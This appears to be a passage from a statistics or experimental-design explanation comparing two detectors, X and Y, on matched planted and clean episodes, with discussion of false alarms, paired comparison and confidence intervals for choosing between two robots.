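Matching the episodes also shows how much of X's detection rate comes from telling planted episodes from clean ones. X raised an alarm in 36 planted episodes and 16 clean ones. That leaves 24 clean episodes without an alarm, so X raised an alarm only in the planted version in at most 24 of the 40 pairs. Y did so in at least 26. X may have made some of its detections because it raises alarms so often.

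Forty pairs would still be a small test. The 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates overlap, running from about 77% to 96% for X and 55% to 82% for Y. The designer would want more episodes before choosing between two real robots, and enough different people to be sure the result did not depend on a few patient packers.
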